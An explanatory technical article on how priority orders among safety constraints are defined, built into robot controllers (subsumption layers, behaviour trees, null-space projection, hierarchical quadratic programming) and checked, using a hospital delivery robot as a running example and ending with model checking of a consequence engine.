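# Verifying the priority order of safety constraints in learned robot controllers

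## What does it mean for one safety constraint to outrank another?

A robot's controller turns sensor readings into motor commands, following a rule called its policy. Engineers write some policies by hand and train others, usually as neural networks, on demonstrations or by trial and error. Designers want the policy to satisfy several safety conditions at once, but some situations make this impossible, so they rank the conditions in advance. Verifying the ranking means establishing that when two conditions conflict, the robot gives up the lower-ranked one.

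The designers of a wheeled robot that delivers supplies inside a hospital might give it three constraints, in order of priority: do not strike a person, stay inside the permitted zone, and deliver on time. A constraint is a condition the robot should meet, together with a measure of how badly the robot violates it. Here the measures could be the number of people struck, the metres travelled outside the zone and the minutes of delay, with zero for full compliance. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", are a familiar example of such a ranking: a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. In the story, the robot's makers have strengthened the third law so much that a danger to the robot balances a casually worded order, and the robot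 runs in circles. This could not happen if obedience strictly outranked self-protection.

The way a constraint measures violations affects how a robot behaves when it cannot avoid one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car and a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the measure records only whether the car broke the limit, it scores a small excess the same as a large one. The paper suggests counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, it suggests measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Its formalism has no notion of an infeasible problem, so if every possible outcome is bad, the car must still take the least bad one.

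### Strict priority and weighted sums

Suppose the hospital robot rounds a corner and finds a person in its path. Action A is to swerve across the zone boundary. Nobody gets hurt, but the robot travels 5 metres outside the zone and arrives 10 minutes late. Action B is to carry on. The robot hits the person but satisfies the other two constraints. Listed in order of rank, the violations are (0, 5, 10) for A and (1, 0, 0) for B.

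Strict priority means that no gain on a lower-ranked constraint justifies any loss on a higher-ranked one. To compare two actions, we find the first entry from the left where their lists differ. The action with the smaller number there is preferred, regardless of the later entries. The first entries here are 0 and 1, so A is preferred. Strict priority is also called lexicographic priority, because dictionaries order words in the same way.

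The common alternative is a weighted sum, in which the robot multiplies each violation by a weight, adds the results and takes the action with the lowest total. With weights (10, 1, 1), A totals 15 and B totals 10, so the robot strikes the person to save 5 metres and 10 minutes. Raising the first weight to 100 fixes this case. But if the detour takes 200 minutes, perhaps because a door locks behind the robot, A totals 205 and B totals 100, so the robot strikes the person again. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same difficulty in learned driving, where engineers who tune weights by hand have no intuitive guide to the right balance. It lists lexicographic ordering as one way to do without weights.

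Finite weights can reproduce strict priority when violations are bounded and come in discrete steps. Each weight must then be large enough that one step on its constraint costs more than the worst possible total on everything ranked below. If constraint *i* has weight *wᵢ*, smallest step *sᵢ* and largest possible violation *Mᵢ*, the condition is

*wᵢ sᵢ* > Σ *wⱼ Mⱼ*, summed over all constraints *j* ranked below *i*.

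Suppose the hospital counts delay in whole minutes up to 240, and distance outside the zone in whole metres up to 20. Delay gets weight 1. The penalty for one metre must exceed 240, so the zone gets weight 241. The penalty for striking one person must exceed 20 × 241 + 240 = 5,060, so the first constraint gets weight 5,061. These weights agree with strict priority as long as the bounds hold. A delay of 242 minutes or more has a larger penalty than one metre outside the zone, so the robot will cross the boundary to avoid it.

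*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) treats each driving rule as either satisfied or broken. The planner rewards each satisfied rule with a weight that grows exponentially with the rule's priority. With three rules and the paper's base of 2.01, the weights are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so satisfying the top rule adds more reward than satisfying the other two together. Of the eight possible combinations of satisfied and broken rules, satisfying only the top rule ranks fourth, just above satisfying only the other two. In the paper's example, a car ahead brakes suddenly, and swerving onto the shoulder ranks above colliding because the rule against using the shoulder has lower priority than the rule against collisions.

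Veer and colleagues prove that this reward preserves the ranking for any number of rules. However, it records only whether a trajectory satisfies each rule, not by how much. To separate trajectories of equal rank, they add the average margin by which a trajectory satisfies or breaks the rules, weighting all rules equally. If two plans of equal rank both collide, a better margin on the shoulder rule can therefore make up for a worse violation of the collision rule. The planner also smooths the jump between "broken" and "satisfied" so that it can optimise using gradients, so the reward it uses only approximates the one in the proof.

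When violations vary continuously, this construction cannot be applied because there is no smallest step. Suppose the hospital measures contact with people in joules, and one action involves 0.001 joules less contact than another but 10 minutes more delay. If delay has a weight of 1, the weight on contact must exceed 10,000 to give the right answer. The necessary weight doubles each time the difference in contact halves, so it has no upper limit. More generally, *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) states that sufficiently lopsided weights reproduce the ranking for any given pair of decisions, but the weights needed depend on the pair, and in general no finite setting works for all pairs. Very large weights also make the optimisation numerically unstable.

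Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) recall in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that no single number, whether computed as a sum or by another formula, can represent a lexicographic order on a continuous square. Suppose the violations of two constraints can each be any real number from 0 to 1, and some cost function reproduces the ranking. For each level of the top violation, the cost must rise as the lower violation goes from 0 to 1, so each level occupies an interval of costs with positive length. These intervals cannot overlap, because a larger top violation must always have a higher cost. There would then be uncountably many separate intervals on the number line, each containing a different fraction, but there are only countably many fractions. This rules out a cost function that ranks all pairs of violations correctly. In a known and fixed environment, they also note, a simpler scalar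 reward may suffice for the task at hand.

Strict priority also doesn't suit every pair of demands. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict it to objectives that nobody may trade off, and concede that such cases may be less common in practice. For example, any movement by the hospital robot carries a tiny chance of striking someone, so a robot that put minimizing that chance strictly above punctuality would never move.

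Designers usually relax strict priority by setting a tolerance, which means they accept any risk below some threshold and optimise the rest. Shakerinava and colleagues compare these approaches on a path-planning problem with an unsafe region between start and target. Strict priority produces the longer path around the region, as does a risk limit of exactly zero. A weighted penalty produces a shorter path through the region, as does a risk limit above zero. A tolerance is thus a trade-off that the designers have agreed to in advance, and a verifier has to know its size before calling a lapse a failure.

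### Rankings that leave pairs open

A ranking need not order every pair of constraints. Suppose the hospital ranks not striking a person first but does not rank the zone against punctuality. The ranking is then a partial order. An action with violations (0, 5, 10) and another with (0, 0, 40) are incomparable, because they tie on striking a person, the first is worse on the zone, and the second is worse on time. Censi and colleagues call a ranked set of this kind a rulebook and give a general criterion for comparing outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every constraint on which it does worse, it does better on some constraint ranked above that one.

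In one example, a car whose lane is partly blocked can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside the lane, or leave the lane and pass at a safe distance. Getting past the obstacle is the highest-ranked constraint, and keeping the path short is the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle rank between them, with neither above the other. Stopping is therefore worse than both alternatives, while squeezing past and leaving the lane are incomparable. If the designers then rank lane keeping above clearance, squeezing past becomes the best option, and if they rank clearance higher, leaving the lane does.

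Censi and colleagues value leaving some constraints unranked because it gives freedom to whoever implements the specification. In *PoSafeNet*, Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026) add that some constraints, such as keeping clear of the left and right lane boundaries, have no natural order, and that imposing an arbitrary one makes a controller brittle. When a pair is unranked, either choice complies, so a verifier cannot fail the robot for preferring one constraint, even if it does so consistently.

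### Where a ranking becomes visible

In an empty corridor, the hospital robot satisfies all three constraints, and so would a robot that ranked them in reverse order. The two behave differently only in a conflict state, where no available action satisfies both of two constraints. A thousand uneventful deliveries are therefore evidence that the robot can navigate, but not of how it ranks its constraints. The three constraints form three pairs, each with its own conflicts, so seeing the robot leave the zone to avoid a pedestrian doesn't show whether it would leave the zone to save time.

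Whether a state is a conflict state depends on what the robot can still do. At walking pace, it can brake before it reaches the person and stay in the zone. At twice that speed on a wet floor, leaving the zone may be the only way to avoid hitting the person. The robot can therefore cause a conflict by an earlier decision, and a test that begins in the conflict state will not detect that decision.

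A robot can depart from its ranking in two ways. It commits a priority violation when it breaks a higher-ranked constraint that it could have kept by breaking lower-ranked ones, as when it chooses B although A is available. It commits a needless sacrifice when it breaks a lower-ranked constraint that it could have kept without breaking any higher-ranked one. For example, a robot might miss its delivery time after waiting for an hour beside a clear corridor. Verifiers need both notions because a robot that never leaves its charging station commits no priority violation. Wong and colleagues' definition covers needless sacrifice directly by allowing a policy to violate a constraint only when it is enforcing one of strictly higher priority.

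The same choice can be both a needless sacrifice and a priority violation. Suppose the robot could also have waited inside the zone, with violations (0, 0, 30), but still chose the swerve, with violations (0, 5, 10). Leaving the zone did not benefit the person, so it was a needless sacrifice. The robot also put saving 20 minutes ahead of staying in the zone, which violates the priority of the second constraint over the third.

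Both definitions refer to actions the robot did not take, so a bad outcome alone does not prove a violation under either one. If a person steps out so late that every available action ends in contact, the robot breaks its first constraint without violating the order. To identify a priority violation from a collision log, a reader also needs to know what else the robot could have done.

### Single runs and averages

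"Safety comes first" can be a requirement on every single run or on an average over many. Censi and colleagues rank single runs by their violations, where a run is a complete course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road. Shakerinava and colleagues rank probability distributions over outcomes. In the basic version of their framework, the policy more likely to be safe ranks higher, and expected reward, given safety, decides only between policies with exactly equal probabilities of safety. An option with any chance of the unsafe outcome is therefore worse than every option that is certainly safe.

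They illustrate this with a small grid where some squares carry a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event. From one starting square, the best policy goes left because it is safer, despite a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy goes right for the reward.

An average can hide priority violations that a per-run ranking would reveal. Suppose two policies for the hospital robot are each observed over 10,000 deliveries. The first strikes three people, all of whom stepped out too late for any action to help. The second takes quieter routes and strikes two people, both of whom it could have missed by accepting a delay. The second policy ranks higher by observed strike rate, even though it is the only one that commits priority violations when each run is judged separately.

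The per-run standard applies to what happened in a run, but the robot has only probabilities to guide it when it acts. An action with a one-in-a-million risk of contact can still end in contact. A verifier who works run by run must therefore decide whether "an available action would have kept the constraint" covers any action that would have worked in hindsight, or only one the robot could have recognised from what it had sensed.

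A designer may also maximise reward subject to a limit on the average rate of harm, without any lexicographic ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policy under such a limit may have to choose actions at random and may depend on how often the robot starts in each state. They prove that their lexicographic version, for finite problems under a condition similar to discounting, has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. The difference matters for testing because a policy that randomises can resolve the same conflict correctly in one trial and wrongly in the next, and still meet its limit.

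### Three claims about a ranking

Saying that a robot "puts safety first" can mean any of three things. The first is that someone has written down the constraints, how each is measured, and their order. The second is that a mechanism enforces that order. For instance, the controller's final stage might alter any command that would make the robot hit a person, even if the new command takes the robot out of the zone. The third is that the robot's actual movements follow the order, with no priority violations or needless sacrifices.

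A priority order can be written in a document, implemented in the controller, or followed in the robot's behavior, and each can hold without the next. A hospital may have a correct document that no part of the controller implements. The controller's final stage may apply the right order to everyone it detects, but the robot can still violate that order if its camera misses a person in a white coat against a white wall. A policy trained with ranked objectives may also behave in the right order even though nobody can identify the component responsible.

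Definitions in the literature differ in whether they concern the robot's behavior or the mechanism that produces it. Censi and colleagues deliberately specify only externally observable actions and outcomes, so a robot meets their specification by what it does. Wong and colleagues define compliance by the order in which the policy enforces its constraints, which is part of the mechanism. Applying a result from one definition to the other requires further argument about sensing, actuation and the model of the robot.

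Evidence for these claims can come from testing, proof or inspection. Testing puts the robot, or a simulation of it, in chosen situations and records what it does. A proof shows that the ranking holds in every case covered by a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. Inspection establishes a property from the controller's design, code or weights without observing its behavior. The same method can rely on different kinds of evidence for different tasks. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the navigation and manipulation tasks meet the geometric conditions of their proof, but the camera-based driving task may not, and they describe the safety guarantees for that task as empirical.

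## How is a ranking built into a hand-designed controller?

In a hand-designed controller, engineers can usually identify the part that enforces a ranking. This part, called the arbitration, decides which routine's command reaches the motors. A routine is a piece of the controller with one purpose, such as avoiding people or driving to the next ward. A higher-ranked routine overrides a lower-ranked one by replacing or changing its command. Designs differ in where the override happens, which affects how much of the ranking a verifier can establish by reading the design.

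### Layers and suppression wires

Rodney Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture, which builds a controller in layers, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders around without hitting things, and level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable. Brooks listed levels up to 7 but had built only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. Each layer is a set of small modules that run in parallel and send each other messages along wires. Brooks debugged each layer thoroughly before adding the next, and did not alter it afterwards.

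A new layer influences the older ones through two kinds of wire. A suppressing wire ends at a module's input, where its messages replace the usual input and block the usual source for a fixed time. An inhibiting wire ends at a module's output, where its messages block the output for a fixed time without replacing it. Blocked messages are discarded.

At level 0 of Brooks's robot, a module called Feelforce treats every obstacle on the sonar map as a repelling force and adds the forces. If the total is large enough, the Runaway module sends an escape heading to the Turn module. Turn rotates the robot and passes the heading to Forward, which drives it. At level 1, Wander picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid bends that heading away from obstacles. Avoid's output suppresses Runaway's at the input of Turn.

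Runaway therefore loses control when a message from Avoid arrives at that input. It keeps computing escape headings, but none of them reaches the wheels until the suppression expires. Brooks argues that the design is robust because the lower layers still produce sensible behaviour when a higher layer fails to deliver results in time. However, Runaway regains control only when the suppression expires, so if Avoid sends one heading and then crashes, the robot loses any escape headings that Runaway sends before then. As a separate protection, a module called Collide sends a halt signal straight to Forward when it detects an object dead ahead, and neither of the upper layers intercepts that signal.

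A "higher" layer in this design has a more specific competence, but is not necessarily more important for safety. Avoid, at level 1, overrides Runaway, at level 0, even though level 0 exists to prevent contact. The robot still avoids obstacles because Avoid includes the repelling force in its own calculation. The level 2 path planner sends its headings to the input of Avoid, where they replace Wander's, so Avoid also adjusts planned headings for obstacles. If an engineer instead connected the planner directly to Turn, the layers would keep their numbers and order, but planned headings would bypass Avoid, leaving only the halt signal to prevent a collision.

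Trojanek (2013), in *Model-driven engineering approach to design and implementation of robot control system*, notes that Brooks introduced layers, suppression and inhibition informally, and models them precisely. Every module belongs to a layer, every suppression or inhibition has a positive duration, and a module may intercept messages only in its own layer or below. Software can check these rules on the wiring diagram before the robot moves. A diagram can satisfy all of them even if an upper layer blocks messages from a collision-avoidance module, because the rules govern the direction of overrides without regard to safety.

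A verifier can read from the wiring diagram which module can override which, and for how long. The diagram doesn't show when a module will send a message or whether Avoid's heading clears the obstacle, because those depend on the code inside the modules and on the sonars. Brooks reports several hours of autonomous operation without a collision, but adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow and that a fast enough object could still hit the robot.

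### Fallback nodes

A behaviour tree puts the ranking in one place, the order of a node's branches, whereas a subsumption controller spreads it over many wires. The tree contains conditions and actions. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) explains that the root sends out a signal called a tick at a fixed frequency, and a node runs only if the tick reaches it. The node then returns Success, Failure or Running. A fallback node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that returns Success or Running. A sequence node ticks its children in the same order but stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running.

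The hospital robot's tree could have a fallback node at the root with three children:

1. a sequence of the condition "person close?" and the action "move away";
2. a sequence of the condition "outside the zone?" and the action "return to the zone";
3. the action "deliver".

In an empty corridor both conditions return Failure, so the tick reaches "deliver", which returns Running. When a person steps out, the first condition returns Success on the next tick and "move away" starts running. The fallback node stops there, so "deliver" receives no tick and loses control. According to the documentation of Forester, a framework for writing behaviour trees, a reactive fallback likewise halts the running child when an earlier child changes from Failure to Success or Running.

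When a child of the fallback node returns Failure, the node tries the next child, whatever the reason for the failure. If "move away" finds no free path and returns Failure, the sequence fails too, and the robot resumes its delivery with a person standing in front of it. The designer can prevent this by ending the avoidance branch with a stop action that returns Running for as long as the person is close.

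The tree also ranks routines, while the hospital's document ranks constraints. The branch order therefore doesn't prevent a needless sacrifice, such as the "move away" routine taking the robot out of the zone when it could have stayed inside.

Colledanchise and Ögren prove that a fallback node can reproduce a subsumption design. In their version of subsumption, every controller outputs a command and a yes-or-no signal for whether it needs to act, and the motors follow the command from the highest-priority controller that signals "yes". To translate this into a tree, they place the controllers under a fallback node from highest to lowest priority. Each controller returns Running if it needs to act and Failure if it doesn't. The node then selects the first controller that returns Running, which is the one subsumption would select.

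Their example has three controllers: stop if overheated, recharge if needed, and do other tasks. Each returns Running or Failure, which gives eight combinations. The robot stops in the four where the overheating controller returns Running, recharges in two of the others, does other tasks in one, and does nothing in the last. Here the most safety-critical controller has the highest priority, whereas Brooks put contact avoidance in the bottom layer.

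The proof covers an architecture simpler than Brooks's, because its choice of action depends only on the present state. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) defines reactive architectures as those that select an action from the current input alone. Brooks's suppression wires don't fit this definition, since a message from several seconds ago can still block a module. A verifier who rewrites a controller like his as a fallback node has to model the suppression timers separately or show that they make no difference.

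Whether a fallback node keeps enforcing its order depends on the type of node. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a variant with memory, which does not tick a failed child again until the whole node has finished. If the hospital robot used this variant, it would check for people once, at the start of the delivery, and would not interrupt the delivery for anyone who appeared later. They mark such nodes with an asterisk, but a node's name in software may not make this behavior clear. According to documentation hosted by ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, one library's plain "Fallback" does not tick earlier children again once a later child returns Running. To keep checking for people, the programmer needs the library's "ReactiveFallback", which restarts from the first child, according to documentation from LAAS, a French research laboratory.

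According to the ROS documentation, the reactive node can have only one asynchronous child, meaning one that can keep running from tick to tick. The node raises an error if it has more, unless the programmer disables the check. Every child in the published translation of subsumption can return Running, so a programmer cannot copy that translation into this node unchanged. The hospital tree has the same problem because three of its actions take time.

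A verifier can thus read the order of the routines from the tree, and can tell from the node types whether that order persists. Biggar and colleagues prove that replacing a subtree in a verified tree has no wider effects than replacing a single action, so engineers can recheck the changed part alone. However, the tree does not show that "person close?" detects people, or that every action returns the right status. A drone's tree can contain a battery priority that fails in operation, and model checking is used to find this kind of fault.

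### Checking a command before it runs

A fallback node chooses a routine before the routine's output is known. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) adds a check on the command itself. It uses arbitration graphs, in which each behaviour has its own precondition and returns a command, such as a planned trajectory, instead of the status that a behaviour tree node returns.

On each cycle, the arbitrator discards the behaviours whose preconditions fail and sorts the rest, for example by a fixed priority. It computes the first behaviour's command and passes it to a verifier, a separate piece of code that accepts or rejects commands. If the verifier accepts the command, the robot executes it. Otherwise the arbitrator tries the next behaviour. A behaviour that is ranked first can therefore still be rejected before its command reaches the motors.

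Spieker and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. They made the precondition for changing lanes too optimistic, then had another car approach fast from behind in the target lane. Without the verifier, the car began its lane change at 1.9 seconds and crashed at 5.3 seconds. With the verifier, every behaviour had to supply a fail-safe trajectory, a backup manoeuvre that avoids every position the other vehicles could reach. The backup for the lane change overlapped with those positions, so the verifier rejected the command. The arbitrator chose to follow the lane instead, and the car slowed down until the other had passed. The experiment shows that the mechanism catches a planted fault in a handcrafted scenario, but it doesn't measure how often the mechanism would prevent accidents in traffic.

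Spieker and colleagues add fallback layers for when the verifier rejects every ordinary option. The car can continue its last manoeuvre, switch to the fail-safe trajectory, or make an emergency stop. The system must always have something to execute, so the emergency stop skips verification. They therefore require it to be simple and reliable. They also state that an accepted command is safe only under the verifier's assumptions, such as how fast other cars can move.

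A verifier that only accepts or rejects commands can undermine a ranking. In the driving version, a command must be drivable, obey traffic rules and pass the collision check, so the verifier rejects a command that breaks a traffic rule just as it rejects one that causes a collision. Suppose the hospital robot's verifier rejects any command that would strike a person or leave the zone. When someone blocks the corridor, it rejects both carrying on and swerving, and the robot makes an emergency stop. If the floor is too wet for the robot to stop in time, it hits the person. This is a priority violation, because the robot could have avoided the person by swerving out of the zone. To follow the ranking, the arbitrator would have to search again without the zone check before stopping. The framework allows different verifiers at different levels of the graph, so a designer could add this second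 search.

The order is also harder to read when the arbitrator does not use a fixed priority. Spieker and colleagues allow arbitrators to choose by cost or at random instead. A verifier needs the cost function to know which behaviour a cost-based arbitrator puts first, and that behaviour can change from one moment to the next.

### Null-space projection

Subsumption and behaviour trees mostly select one routine at a time. Engineers call a robot arm redundant if it has more joints than its main task requires, and such an arm can often carry out two tasks at once. A surgical arm, for example, might hold a needle on its line while moving its elbow away from a nurse.

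At any given posture, a matrix *J*, the Jacobian, converts the joint speeds *v* into the speed of the task, *x* = *Jv*. With spare joints, many choices of *v* produce the same *x*. The pseudo-inverse *J*⁺ = *J*ᵀ(*JJ*ᵀ)⁻¹ picks the smallest of them, *J*⁺*x*. To add a second task, the controller multiplies its requested joint speeds *u* by the matrix *N* = *I* − *J*⁺*J*, which *ToMPC* (2026), a recent paper on robotic manipulation, also uses to rank tasks. The command is

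*v* = *J*⁺*x* + *Nu*.

Since *JN* = *J* − *JJ*⁺*J* = 0, the second term moves the joints only within the null space of *J*, the set of joint motions that do not change the speed of the first task.

Suppose an arm has two joints and its first task requires the joint speeds to sum to 1. Then *J* = (1, 1) and the task's own solution is (0.5, 0.5). The rows of *N* are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If the second task would add joint speeds of (1, 0), multiplying by *N* changes them to (0.5, −0.5). The total is (1, 0), and the speeds still sum to 1. If the second task would add (1, 1), multiplying by *N* gives (0, 0), because the whole addition would change the sum. The multiplication enforces the ranking by removing only the part of the second task's contribution that would disturb the first task.

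Plain projection protects the higher task but can sacrifice the lower one needlessly. Suppose the second task is to run joint 1 at a speed of 0.7, and on its own it would command (0.7, 0). Projection turns this into (0.35, −0.35), so the total is (0.85, 0.15) and joint 1 runs too fast. The command (0.7, 0.3) would have satisfied both tasks. *Improving Redundancy Availability* (2020) gives the established formula that finds it:

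*v* = *J*₁⁺*x*₁ + *N*₁(*J*₂*N*₁)⁺(*x*₂ − *J*₂*J*₁⁺*x*₁).

The last bracket is the part of the second task that the first task's solution leaves undone, here 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The factors in front convert it into the null-space motion (0.2, −0.2), and adding this to the first task's solution gives (0.7, 0.3). *Prioritized Inverse Kinematics* (2019) includes a similar requirement in its definition of priority, so a controller that does nothing, or does unnecessary things, does not preserve the order.

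The guarantee holds only at postures where *JJ*ᵀ has an inverse, a condition that *Redundancy Resolution at Position Level* (2022) states for the classical formula. This condition can fail when an arm is fully stretched, because no joint motion then moves the hand further out. Near such postures the formula produces very large joint speeds, so designers often add a small damping term λ² to *JJ*ᵀ before inverting it. *JN* is then no longer exactly zero. With λ = 0.1 in the two-joint example, the request for (1, 0) changes the sum by 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. *Dexterous Control of an 11-DOF Redundant Robot for CT-Guided Needle Insertion* (2025) treats an error of this kind as negligible. With damping, the ranking holds only to within a small tolerance, which a verifier can compute from λ and the Jacobian.

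### Inequalities and hierarchical quadratic programming

The projection formula handles equations, such as a sum that must equal 1. Safety constraints are more often inequalities, such as keeping a joint within its limits or keeping the arm at least half a metre from a person. *Safety-related Tasks within the Set-Based Task-Priority Inverse Kinematics Framework* (2019) describes methods that extend the priority scheme to inequalities.

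*Handling robot constraints within a Set-Based Multi-Task Priority Inverse Kinematics Framework* (2019) reports an experiment in which limits on six joints ranked above the position of the arm's hand. The limits were tight enough to take effect during the motion, and the hand then left its path, as the ranking requires. The experimenters then added a lowest-ranked task that steered joints away from their limits. This reduced the number of conflicts between the joint limits and the hand's position, so only two joints reached a limit and the hand followed its path more closely.

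Hierarchical quadratic programming handles equations and inequalities together by solving one optimisation problem per priority level. The solver first finds the joint speeds that violate the top level's constraints least. It then sets that smallest violation as a limit and, among the joint speeds within that limit, finds those that violate the next level's constraints least, and so on down the ranking. A lower-ranked task loses control when the solver excludes joint speeds that would serve it, before producing a command.

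In the two-joint example, suppose the top level requires each joint speed to stay between −0.8 and 0.8, the next requires the speeds to sum to 1, and the lowest calls for the extra (1, 0). The top two levels limit the commands to the line segment from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2). Because the lowest level favours joint 1, the solver returns (0.8, 0.2), which satisfies that level as far as the other two allow.

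Suppose the middle level required a sum of 2 instead. No permitted speeds reach it, so the solver returns (0.8, 0.8), with a sum of 1.6. *Kinematic Control of Redundant Robots* (2022) handles this situation by slowing the main task until the joints can follow it. Slowing down does not help when the path itself conflicts with a limit on the hand's position. In the paper's simulation of such a conflict, the hand stopped at the limit in one direction and kept following the path in the other two.

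A program with several levels may still contain trade-offs inside a level. *Manipulability maximization in constrained inverse kinematics of surgical robots* (2024) gives the higher level one task, keeping the instrument pivoting about the point where it enters the patient. The lower level uses weights to trade off the instrument's pose against a measure of how freely the arm can move. Slack variables let the solver exceed the joint limits with a penalty. A verifier can read all of this from the problem's definition, but cannot tell from the number of levels alone which demands have strict priority over which others.

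### Stages after the arbitration

The arbitration's output may pass through other software before it reaches the motors. Suppose the two-joint arm uses plain projection, which produces (1, 0), and the motor driver then clips every joint speed at 0.8. The arm moves at (0.8, 0), so the sum of the joint speeds falls to 0.8 and the first task fails.

The projection worked as designed, and a proof that *JN* = 0 would still be correct, but the lower-ranked task caused the failure. Without that task's contribution, the command would have been (0.5, 0.5), which clipping leaves unchanged. The command (0.8, 0.2) was also available, and it satisfies the speed limits and the first task, but not the second. The clipped command therefore violates the priority order. Scaling the whole command down to the limit would give (0.8, 0) again, so the controller has to shrink only the second task's contribution,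 from (0.5, −0.5) to (0.3, −0.3), or include the limits in the optimisation from the start.

Real controllers have the same structure. The needle-insertion robot described above computes a projected command, which may exceed the joints' position and speed limits. It then uses a quadratic program to find a nearby command within those limits. If "nearby" means the smallest change in joint speeds, this step turns (1, 0) into (0.8, 0), just as clipping does. To preserve the ranking, the program must also include the first task as a constraint or heavily penalise departures from it. The method in *Motion Control of Redundant Robots with Generalised Inequality Constraints* (2021) instead treats the limits as hard bounds while computing the joint speeds, so that the remaining joints can take over some of the motion.

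A verifier therefore has to trace a command to the motors through every speed limiter, smoothing filter and motor driver that can change it, including any firmware from another manufacturer. The same applies when a safety layer corrects a neural network's output, since later clipping can undo the correction. If the verifier cannot read one of these stages, inspection can show what command enters that stage but not how the robot will move.

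## Can model checking prove that a written ranking is obeyed?

Model checking can settle whether, in a model of the controller and its surroundings, an override happens whenever it should. Reading a wiring diagram or behaviour tree isn't enough, because the answer also depends on sensor readings, timers and which branch was running a moment ago. A model checker explores every state the model can reach, and either proves that a formula holds throughout or returns a counterexample, a run where the formula fails.

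### From a ranking to a formula

Engineers write these formulas in temporal logic, which adds symbols such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The hospital robot's tree puts "move away" first, so its designers could check

□("person close?" succeeds → "move away" runs).

This formula covers one routine and refers only to the current state. A formula for a ranking of constraints must also cover actions the robot did not take, because priority violations and needless sacrifices both depend on them. If every action either keeps or breaks each constraint, strict priority comes down to one condition: whenever the chosen action breaks a constraint, every alternative must break either the same constraint or a higher-ranked one that the chosen action keeps.

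Suppose the hospital robot swerves out of the zone when it could have waited inside. The condition holds when swerving is compared with carrying on, which would have struck someone, but fails when swerving is compared with waiting, which would have obeyed the zone constraint and struck nobody. Checking the condition therefore requires a model that contains the predicted results of every available action, including the ones the robot rejects.

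### A filter that puts humans first

In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Lab built a robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates each available action and uses the predicted outcomes to narrow the choice. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, re-implemented the engine in a form they could verify.

In the original scenario, a human walks towards a hole in the ground. The robot normally avoids colliding with people, but it may block the human's path, and even collide, if the human would otherwise fall in. Winfield's team suggested scoring each predicted outcome 0 if the human or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

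They tested a version on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots. Other e-pucks played the humans, heading for the hole but swerving to avoid obstacles, so the robot could divert them by driving towards them. The robot never fell in, and when there was only one "human", it diverted it on every run. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, on which "human" moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both. The percentages therefore don't measure whether the robot obeyed the ranking, since a fall may have been unavoidable whatever the robot did.

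The e-pucks chose actions by a weighted sum of four quantities: closeness to the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the humans, and closeness to the humans. The 2015 version replaces the sum with a filter. For one type of actor *h*, such as humans, and a set of actions *A*, the filter keeps

{*a* ∈ *A* : *S*(*h*, *a*) ≤ *S*(*h*, *a′*) for every *a′* ∈ *A*},

where *S*(*h*, *a*) is the total severity of the outcomes that the simulation predicts for actors of type *h* if the robot takes action *a*. The engine filters all available actions by harm to humans, then filters the survivors by harm to the robot. From what remains, the robot picks the action that takes it closest to its goal.

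Suppose the robot has three actions, with 2014-style scores written as (human, robot). Driving to the goal lets the human fall and scores (10, 0). Blocking the human's path causes a collision and scores (4, 4). Blocking it from the other side causes a collision, sends the robot into the hole, and scores (4, 14). The human filter removes the first action, even though it is the best for the robot. The robot filter then removes the third, so the robot takes the second.

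The ranking is strict between humans and the robot, but within the human level the engine adds up severities. A collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall (10) to avoid bumping into three (12). Designers may want this trade-off, but ensuring that no number of collisions can outweigh a fall would require a separate level for each kind of harm.

### Checking every combination of outcomes

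Dennis and colleagues used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker that explores the possible executions of a Java program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that AJPF checks the code the agent will run, but does so beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down. Engineers don't have to write a separate model of the decision code, and such a model might differ from the code itself.

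AJPF can check formulas about what an agent believes, so Dennis and colleagues changed the engine to store as beliefs the predicted outcomes of every action and the set of actions it selected. The formulas can then also refer to the actions it rejected.

They then tested the engine without any particular world around it. An artificial environment offered it four abstract actions, *a*₁ to *a*₄. For each action, any combination of four outcomes could occur: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 cases in total, and AJPF explored them all. It proved that

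□(*a*₁ selected and human falls under *a*₁ → human falls under *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄).

The engine thus selects an action predicted to drop a human into the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. This follows from the scores, because an action with a predicted fall totals at least 10 for the human and one without totals at most 4. Model checking also verifies that the code filters actions this way in every case, applying the filters in the right order and handling ties correctly.

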